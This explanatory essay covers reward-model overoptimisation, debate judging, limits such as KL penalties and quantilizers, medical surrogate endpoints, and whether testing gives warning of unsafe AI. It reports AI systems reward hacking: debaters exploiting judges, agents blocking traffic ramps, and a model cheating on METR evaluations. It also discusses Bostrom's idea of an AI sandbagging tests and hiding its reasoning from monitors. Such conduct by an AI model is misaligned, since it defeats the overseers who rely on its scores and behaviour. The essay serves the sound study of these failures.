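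Reading a debate raised individual human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is only a little better than chance. Questioning a single adviser did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Combining group members' answers in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

AI judges gained much less. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85 to 79 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models started with far more correct answers than people did, so there were fewer errors for a debate to correct and more right answers that it could overturn. When Carro and colleagues let panels of similar judges discuss a question, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer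 tended to give way more often.

These judges only had to choose an answer. If developers use the judge's decisions as a training signal, they are again optimising for approval, with two debaters instead of one author. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments on such training. In one, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

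How well debate works also depends on how far ahead of the judge the debaters are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. At any fixed gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but success in all four games declined as the stronger system improved.

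## How far a reward model can be optimised, and what limits help

Debate is meant to make the judge more reliable. Developers can also accept an imperfect judge and limit how hard they optimise against it, but they need to know when further optimisation stops helping. Finding that point with human judges is expensive because it takes many careful ratings at every level of optimisation.

### A model in place of people

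Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treating its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting behaviour.

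The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas describe the change in gold score, R, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In each formula, α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the losses build up. Both values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

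In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Both formulas then keep falling without limit. Few developers would get that far with best-of-N. If the peak came at N = 100, losing the entire gain would take about 5 million samples per answer. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each training step starts where the last one ended.

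Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-N formula passed a test on new data, since the researchers settled on it after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

### What moves the peak

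Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell only after more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only those two language model sizes.

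Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because independent, normally distributed noise would not have caused it. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and training then pushes length past the point where this is true. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

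Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Some changes to a model add to the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score, so a safe limit for one method may be wrong for another. The usual KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training sooner. This result could depend heavily on the training settings.

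Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

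### Why the safe budget grows so slowly

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The budget is one limit on how much optimisation can improve answers. If the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n random answers is typically about σ√(2 log n) above average. A budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K answers, so the gain in true quality cannot exceed σ√(2K), even for someone who knows the quality of every answer.

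The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the model, the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the comparisons carry no information about any answer outside those pairs. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2M answers. The exact bound on the gain is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

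The two ceilings meet when K is about log M. Each extra nat multiplies the number of candidates the proxy must tell apart by about 2.7, so the data must grow by the same factor. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only 2.3 more nats. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by only 40 per cent. Doubling the square root would require raising M to the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

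Exceeding the budget is wasteful in this model but does no harm, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. It gives every answer outside the comparisons an average score. A neural network may instead give a very high score to an answer unlike any in its training data, and a larger budget leaves a policy more room to find them.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score.

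For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak across ten training runs, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The gain clearly grows very slowly with data. It is harder to tell whether it grows as √log M or as log M, since log M accounted for 99.0 per cent and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage, at least with noiseless labels. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to about 95 or 96 per cent.

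The evidence for the budget is weaker. Choosing among 8,192 answers corresponds to about 8 nats, well below the 12.6 nats that log M would imply for the largest dataset. Aouad and colleagues also added data by adding prompts, so larger datasets were always more varied. Since the test prompts were new, all of the gain came from generalising across prompts, which the theory represents by the single number p. They leave tests with human preferences and with policy training for later work.

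### The gold model is also a proxy

Both studies measure how far a small proxy model departs from a large gold model. The gold model can itself be wrong about what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would reward the appearance of a grasp, and a proxy that copied it perfectly would show no overoptimisation even though the robot was not holding the ball.

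A reward learned from an AI judge adds another layer of approximation, because it compresses another model's approximation of human values (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). Gold models and proxies may also share mistakes, because they learn from similar text. If they do, the measured curves could make optimisation look safer than it is.

Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy was a hand-made score that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for correct answers. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. During training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero.

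That line stayed flat even though the model mostly stopped answering. Before training, it gave a usable answer to 90 per cent of the 320 test questions, and afterwards to 10.9 per cent, so the share with a correct answer fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent. The signed reward changed little, from about +0.10 to +0.04 by these figures, because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

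The cause may have been simple truncation. The score kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, but the software cut every response off at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and as responses grew, the cutoff removed that line. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and they trained it only once, with a weak KL penalty. The study shows how completely optimising a crude proxy can displace the task, but not how well a learned reward model would have done.

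The divergence figures are also hard to compare with Gao's. Sahoo and Shenk logged a value of about 0.007 after 45 of 476 training steps, when accuracy on a smaller test set had already dropped from 50 to 33 per cent. A divergence of 0.007 nats over whole responses could change accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. Part of the drop may be chance, but the logged figure is probably an average per token, which would make the divergence over a whole response far larger. Anyone who reuses a "safe" KL value from another experiment needs to check whether it was measured per token or per response.

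### Stopping early

If the target rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop training before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for when to stop that doesn't require measuring the target. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction across it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

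The same thing happens in a square field with a fence around it. Suppose the proxy rises fastest 20 degrees north of east and the target rises fastest 20 degrees south of east. Someone who follows the proxy from the middle of the field improves both until they reach the eastern fence. From there they can raise the proxy only by walking north along the fence, which lowers the target. The angle between the two directions is still 40 degrees, but the fence prevents any further movement east, which would improve both.

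The rule divides the proxy's gain per step by its gain per step in the open field. Training stops when this ratio falls below sin θ, where θ is the largest angle the developers think possible between the proxy and the target. Along the fence the ratio is sin 20°, or 0.34. If θ is 40°, the threshold is 0.64 and the walker stops at the fence. If the developers are sure that the angle is at most 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and the walker is right to carry on north, because any target within 10° of the proxy would also improve.

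Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, harder optimisation eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the roughly four fifths of experiments with no fall to prevent, stopping early could only reduce the reward. These proxies were generated randomly, and one chosen by a careful designer might fail more or less often.

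The rule also needs a trustworthy value of θ. If the true angle is larger than the value used, the rule may give no protection. Developers could estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour, but this relies on the experts judging correctly.

A simpler approach is to monitor the target and stop optimising when it falls. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy and possibly for AI, but raises several difficulties. People may not be able to tell that the target is falling if it depends on things they cannot measure. The damage may appear long after the optimisation that caused it. An unrelated event, such as a natural disaster, may cause a decline or hide one. If the target falls from the first step, as it can in his model, stopping only limits the loss. For AI, the approach also requires a system that lets people switch it off, which Neth considers an easier problem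 than finding the ideal proxy.

The legal experiment shows the first difficulty on a small scale. Its true reward used the correct answers, yet an observer tracking it would have had little reason to stop training. Counting unanswered questions as failures would have exposed the problem within the first tenth of training.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

In a sequence of decisions, an ordinary KL penalty measures how much the new policy's choice of actions differs from the old policy's in the same situations. Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained the traffic system that blocked the on-ramps, argue for comparing the situations the two policies reach, because one unusual action can affect the rest of a run. Suppose a policy departs from its predecessor in one action out of 1,000, choosing something the predecessor would have chosen only 1 per cent of the time. The average divergence per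 action is just 0.005 nats. Yet the policy may spend the other 999 moves in a situation its predecessor seldom reached, and a penalty on situations counts all of those moves.

They also replace KL with another measure, the chi-squared divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

χ² = the average, over cases drawn from π_ref, of (π/π_ref − 1)²,

where π/π_ref is how many times more often the new policy produces each case. This choice leads to a guarantee. Measure proxy and target in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be the correlation between them there. Then

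gain in target ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

A proxy consists of a part that tracks the target and a remainder uncorrelated with the target. A new policy can raise the average of the remainder, but χ² divergence limits the size of that rise. Any gain in the proxy beyond this limit must come from the part that tracks the target.

The formula can be checked against the three-answer example, using figures calculated here from Gans's numbers. A policy that always gives the bad answer has a χ² of 49. The formula guarantees it a quality of at least 0.37, and its actual quality is 0.40. The policy with the best guarantee gives the good answer about 95 per cent of the time and the bad one about 5 per cent. Its guaranteed quality is 0.83 and its actual quality is about 0.875, slightly better than the peak of 0.86 under Gans's method.

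Penalising chi-squared divergence also prevents the exploit that heavy tails allow under a KL penalty. The policy that reached an enormous reward through one output in 100,000 had a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 90 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that penalties on situations reduced reward hacking more than penalties on actions did. The guarantee is attractive because the correlation it needs comes from ordinary cases, which people can sample and check. But a small sample can miss rare bad answers. Someone who reads twenty answers in Gans's example will probably see only good and middling ones. If both kinds appear, score and quality correlate perfectly in the sample (r = 1), so the penalty vanishes and the method would choose the bad answer every time.

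In a large environment, developers must also estimate how often a policy reaches each situation, which Karwowski and colleagues note can be resource-intensive and noisy. The penalty also applies to new behaviour whether it is good or bad. It would penalise a traffic system that found an excellent way to merge just as it penalises the one that blocked the ramps.

### Several reward models at once

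An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. Developers can replace a single model's score with the lowest score in the group, or with the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer then scores highly only if no model gives it a low score.

An ensemble of reward models works well when its members make different mistakes. If each of five models independently has a one-in-ten chance of overrating a certain bad answer, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 times. If the error comes from their shared training data, the chance that all five overrate it can be as high as one in ten. An ensemble trained on Gans's flawed reward would probably have this problem, because every member would learn to reward the same spurious feature.

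Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, in the title of one of the cited papers, write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Neth makes the corresponding theoretical point that a set of proxies can still miss something that matters if nobody can measure it.

Taking the lowest score from several reward models can penalise good answers. If each of five models independently has a one-in-five chance of underrating an unusual but excellent answer, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will, and the answer then receives that low score. Developers also have to train and run five models instead of one.

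### Replacing the proxy as training goes on

A fresh reward model, trained on what the system now produces, can correct errors that the old one never had to face. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

an improvement of βd log k over a single round. By this formula, four rounds could safely go four times as far as one and gain four times as much. That is surely too optimistic, since it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that improvement never gets harder. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

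Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a more ambitious method, which updates the proxy in stages. At each stage, the new proxy tracks the features with the largest and smallest effects on the target, so the system gives up what matters least for what matters most. Neth objects that any feature might need tracking at some stage, so people would have to measure all of them, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. The method also requires every other feature to stay constant in the meantime, including ones that nobody can measure, and its proof relies on the compactness condition that he rejects. He still accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

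Retraining on new human judgements only requires people to compare the system's latest outputs, not to list or measure what they care about. They still have to judge those outputs correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that when systems and evaluators adapt to each other, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

Sometimes a designer can repair the proxy directly. Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correct answers. A bare "Yes" scored about −1.1 on their proxy, while the trained model's long responses averaged about +1.0, so this reward would have to exceed 2 for a short correct answer to score as well. They also suggest asking for the answer first and stopping the length reward before the response reaches its length limit. Both changes are easy, but a designer has to understand the failure before making them.

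### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of limit in 2016, the quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top share q, and picks one of those at random. A value of q = 1 means no optimisation, and a value close to zero means taking the best. Gans's three answers show the effect:

| Share kept | Chance of the bad answer | Expected quality |
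|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.743 |
| Top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

The top half contains the bad answers, which are 2 per cent of all answers, and good answers, which are 48 per cent. Its average quality is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.48 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.88. Keeping a smaller share lowers the average, because the bad answers are at the very top and only good ones are removed. If the share kept is below about 6.4 per cent of all answers, an unselected answer would be better on average.

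A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as common as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes some kind of harm once in a million outputs, sampling from the top 1 per cent will cause it at most once in 10,000. This holds whatever the harmful outputs score, and nobody has to identify them in advance. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than N times as common. Best-of-2 therefore has the same guarantee as sampling from the top half, though in this example its quality is only 0.81.

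The guarantee depends on the reference policy. If that policy is already harmful one time in ten, keeping the top 10 per cent guarantees nothing, because everything kept could be harmful. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. A system that takes ten steps and chooses each from the top half could make a particular sequence of steps 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. If it instead ranked complete ten-step plans and sampled once from the top half, no plan could become more than twice as common, but the system would have to predict how each plan turns out.

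The remaining problem is choosing q. The top half looks like an obvious choice only because the table includes the true quality. Someone with only the proxy scores would see the average proxy score keep rising as the selection narrowed to the top 2 per cent.

### What the limits cost

All of these limits give up some true improvement whenever the proxy would have stayed accurate without them. With a perfect proxy and normally distributed quality, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent would produce answers averaging 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the best of a million would reach about 4.9, so the limit would give up nearly half the possible gain.

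A moderate limit usually sacrifices less than that. Aouad and colleagues' bound allows a gain of at most 4 standard deviations for a budget of 8 nats, and 2.8 for a budget of 4 nats. Halving the budget therefore lowers the maximum gain by less than a third. A developer who wants clearer summaries or politer customer service can probably accept this, especially as the proxy is least reliable in the last part of the gain.

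If the target is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs are vastly better than the rest, most of the value might lie in one answer out of a million, such as a design for a drug that works when nearly all the others fail. A limit that keeps the system close to familiar answers would then lose most of that value. Developers would do better to check the top candidates, for example with laboratory tests, than to choose at random among the top 1 per cent.

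## Whether testing under ordinary conditions gives warning

Laboratory tests can screen out drugs that don't work, and many people expect testing to screen out dangerous AI systems in the same way. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher presents this as an obvious objection to predictions of catastrophe. Developers would keep a new system in a closed, simulated environment and watch how it handled realistic situations. They would release it only after many trials in which it seemed to pose no risk.

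The objection is strongest when the simulation closely resembles the world the system will enter. Developers could also test in stages and discard any system that misbehaved while it was still weak. Other industries get good results this way. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, gives carmakers as an example: they first crash-test cars and try them on quiet roads. A defect that escapes these checks usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. Danaher notes that engineers routinely judge AI systems by their past behaviour, and that this has been reasonably reliable so far.

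### What a clean record can rule out

Statistics supports the objection as long as the test cases and the later cases come from the same source. Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing this, so the developers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower.

Arbital compares testing under ordinary conditions to drawing balls from a barrel. Draws from barrel A support conclusions about later draws from barrel A, but they guarantee nothing about barrel B. If 1 per cent of the situations a system meets after release are of a kind missing from the tests, the system could fail in all of them, so more tests of the old kind can never bring the upper limit on its overall failure rate below 1 per cent.

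The lack of a guarantee is not by itself a reason to expect failure. Nobody doubts that electrons will have the same mass next year, even though no one has measured it yet. Arbital therefore accepts that draws from one barrel can be informative about a similar barrel, and looks for specific reasons why a weak AI system and a powerful one might differ. For example, the powerful system chooses from more options and may know it is being tested.

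Yudkowsky illustrates the second reason with a con man. On Wednesday, a stranger is supposed to give you a billion dollars in a transaction that would let him steal ten billion from you if he were a con man. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show whether he is honest, because an honest man and a con man would both hand them over. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first.

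Clean test results make ordinary faults less likely, but they are no evidence against a fault that never appears during testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 in 100 candidate systems are safe, 9 have an ordinary fault that each test has an even chance of exposing, and 1 has a fault that testing never exposes. After ten clean tests, the chance that a system has an ordinary fault falls from 9 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, while the chance that it has the hidden fault rises slightly, from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The result is the same whether the hidden fault is deceit or a flaw that appears only when the system has tools it does not yet have.

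In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI planning a treacherous turn might deliberately fail some tests to hide its abilities, and disguise its thinking if it suspected surveillance. Danaher compares this with sceptical theism, the view that apparently pointless suffering may serve a divine purpose that humans cannot understand. Danaher worries that if no good behaviour can count as evidence of safety, a self-driving car might already be concealing a superior intelligence. Danaher thinks one could treat this as a sign that Bostrom's idea is absurd, or accept it and conclude that all AI research should stop.

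An intermediate position is possible. An investor can ignore a business partner's warm handshake, which con artists also cultivate, and still be reassured by audited accounts. Arbital proposes getting similar evidence about an AI system by recording its thought processes from the beginning, so that the log includes its first intention to hide anything. Bostrom doubts that this opportunity would last long, because a system might conceal the intention soon after forming it. But his claim is about particular monitoring methods, and researchers can test it.

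Ordinary testing can also give warning if a system develops its abilities in a fortunate order. Arbital describes a hypothetical smile-maximiser that learns to draw cartoon faces before it understands how its programmers would react. It would then reveal its flawed criterion while it was still harmless. The programmers would still have to recognise the cartoons as a small version of a serious problem, and they might just find them cute. If the system learned to predict their reactions first, it would not show them the cartoons, and they would miss this warning.

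### A heart drug that passed its test

In a well-documented case from medicine, a trusted proxy failed when people acted on it. Heart attack survivors often have premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do have a higher risk of sudden death. Suppressing the beats therefore looked like a promising way to save lives. A doctor could see from a recording whether a drug had suppressed them, but finding out whether it prevented deaths would take a large trial.

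The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was designed to find out. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial recruited survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered an opening phase, in which doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's premature beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They succeeded with 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

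Every patient in the main comparison had already passed a test based on the proxy. The table gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 22 patients who took them, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

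A doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths in ordinary practice. Among 20 such patients, the trial's rates imply about 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them. But the doctor would have seen the premature beats subside in patient after patient. Even a trial with 50 people in each group would have had about a one-in-five chance of recording no more deaths on the drugs than on placebo.

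Milder problems gave little warning either. Fainting, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances serious enough to end treatment were about as common on the drugs as on placebo.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and that this concern led to the trial. The warning came from records of side effects and could not have come from recordings of successfully suppressed beats.

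Moricizine had not contributed to the excess deaths in the preliminary results, so the researchers tested it in a second trial. That trial also ended early because more patients died on moricizine, even though it too suppressed the beats.

The trial's result applies to a limited set of patients, and the preliminary report left open whether it held for others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for later extending the warning to many kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. Flecainide may still be unsafe for those patients, but their doctors need other evidence to judge that, just as they would if the trial had found a benefit.

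### How a good marker can lead to a bad outcome

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint, and they call the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, discusses the paradox that a treatment can improve a surrogate that is strongly and positively correlated with the true endpoint and still make that endpoint worse.

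A drug can lower an outcome even if it raises a marker that increases the outcome. Suppose the drug raises the marker by 1, and each unit of the marker raises the outcome by 1. If the drug also lowers the outcome by 2 through a route that doesn't involve the marker, its total effect on the outcome is 1 × 1 − 2 = −1.

| | Average marker | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 5 | 5 |
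| With the drug | 6 | 4 |

The marker and the outcome remain correlated within each group. Among people taking the drug, those with higher markers still have better outcomes, because the drug's direct harm lowers all their outcomes by the same amount. Checking the correlation again after treatment would therefore be falsely reassuring. Only comparing outcomes between treated and untreated people reveals the harm.

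Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe two other routes to the paradox. The marker and the outcome may share a cause, such as good general health, which makes them correlated even if the marker has no effect on the outcome. A drug that raises only the marker then brings no benefit, and any side effect makes it harmful overall.

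The drug may also affect patients differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it raises the marker by one unit in 60 of 100 patients and lowers it by one unit in the other 40. Each unit of the marker is worth 1 point of outcome to the first group and 3 points to the second. The marker then rises by 0.2 on average, but the average outcome falls by 0.6, because the marker falls in the patients whose outcomes depend on it most. This happens even though a higher marker is good for every patient and the drug affects the outcome only through the marker.

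### Why validation for one drug may not cover another

Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), which he himself called "rather restrictive". A marker deserves the name of surrogate only if a test for an effect of treatment on the marker is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the central condition, which can be written as

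λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Here λ is the risk of the true outcome at time t, S is the patient's marker up to that time, and Z is the treatment. Once the marker is known, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction. The marker must also predict the outcome, and a treatment effect on the marker must change the average risk.

The drug with the direct effect of −2 does not meet this condition. A patient with a marker of 6 can expect an outcome of 6 without the drug and 4 with it, so the expected outcome still depends on the treatment once the marker is known.

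Few markers could meet the requirement, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Checking it also requires data on the true endpoint, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Difficulties remain even in randomised trials, because researchers measure the marker after treatment begins, and other causes can influence both the marker and the outcome.

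The condition is also specific to a particular treatment. Another drug may move the same marker by the same amount but have a completely different direct effect, so a given reduction in premature beats does not correspond to a fixed number of lives saved. For this reason, *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* recommends specifying the outcome, the class of treatment and the population for which a surrogate is considered reasonable.

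Later methods compare many trials. For each trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effects on the marker and the outcome, then test how well the first effect predicts the second. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how this can give a different answer from checking whether patients with better markers live longer. If a treatment carries a fixed risk of fatal poisoning, larger improvements in the marker may still predict longer survival. If the risk grows in proportion to the improvement, it can cancel the benefit however far the marker moves.

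Researchers can also use data from many trials to calculate how large a drug's effect on the marker must be before they can expect a real benefit. Suppose that across earlier drugs, the average effect was 2 on the marker and 1 on the outcome. Both effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them was 0.8. A new drug that raises the marker by 1 then has a 37 per cent chance of making the outcome worse. The chance falls to about 5 per cent if the drug raises the marker by 2, and to 0.1 per cent if it raises it by 3.

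This calculation treats the new drug as a random draw from the same group as the earlier drugs. A bigger effect on the marker is therefore reassuring only within the range of effects seen in past trials. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that VanderWeele considers using many trials the most effective way to assess the risk of the paradox. They also warn that a new trial in a different population may expose patients to more risk than the earlier trials suggested.

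### Sudden falls as agents become more capable

An AI system can move outside the conditions it was tested under just by becoming more capable, even if its task and reward stay the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on flawed rewards in several simulated environments and varied the agents' capabilities, for example by using larger networks, training for longer or allowing finer control over actions. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

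One environment in "The Effects of Reward Misspecification" was a version of the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. Smaller networks merged a self-driving car onto the highway, while larger ones learned to block the ramp. Tests of the smaller networks would have shown cooperative driving.

These agents were small by today's standards, so the study is mainly of historical interest. It showed that such falls can happen in trained systems, but not that they are typical of current ones.

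A simple model, with invented numbers, explains why the fall can be so abrupt. An agent can choose an honest plan, with a proxy score and a true value of 10, or an exploit, with a proxy score equal to the agent's skill and a true value of −50. The agent always takes the plan with the higher proxy score, so it follows the honest plan as its skill rises from 5 to 9.9. At 10.1 it switches to the exploit, which raises the proxy score by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 60.

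Testers could not have predicted the switch from the agent's earlier behaviour. But the exploit's score had been rising the whole time, so testers who could see how the agent rated the plans it rejected might have noticed a terrible one moving up the ranking.

An agent that optimises less strictly would give more warning. Under the exponential rule from Gans's example, with λ = 1, an agent with a skill of 8 would already choose the exploit about 12 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, which is stricter, it would do so about twice in a billion choices. Stricter optimisation therefore makes the eventual failure worse and removes the occasional small failures that could have revealed it.

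Pan and colleagues suggested comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one to detect unusual behaviour. This can catch a change soon after it happens, when there may still be time to withdraw the agent. It can't predict the change, and it may flag harmless improvements.

### Software that passes its tests

More recent evidence comes from programming, where many evaluations of AI programmers use automated tests as a proxy for usable code. The tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. But the maintainers of a software project also want code that is readable, comes with documentation and its own tests, and fits the rest of the project.

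In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38 per cent of attempts, but on inspection none of it was ready to use as it stood. Common faults included inadequate test coverage, missing documentation and poor formatting.

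METR later asked maintainers to review code that a range of newer agents had written for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automated tests. The agents could not revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors normally do, so the rejection rate would probably have been lower with feedback.

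The tests still had some value. Code that fails them is usually unusable, and many of the rejected solutions needed repair rather than replacement. But the tests are a proxy that omits part of its target, and in these comparisons someone who knew the project could see what they missed by reading the code, without waiting for a disaster.

A test result can also depend on how cheating is scored. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The scoring choice changed the estimate by a factor of at least 23, far more than most differences between competing models. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

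People who examined the runs could see the cheating, so ordinary testing did give a warning in this case. An automated score alone would not have shown it, and would have made the model look much better at honest work than it was.

### What a test in the new conditions would need

The warnings in these cases came from evidence other than the proxy. Reports of side effects raised doubts about flecainide, maintainers found faults by reading code, and METR found cheating by looking at how the model had reached its answers. The deaths among heart patients and the abrupt switches in Pan's simulations were much harder to foresee.

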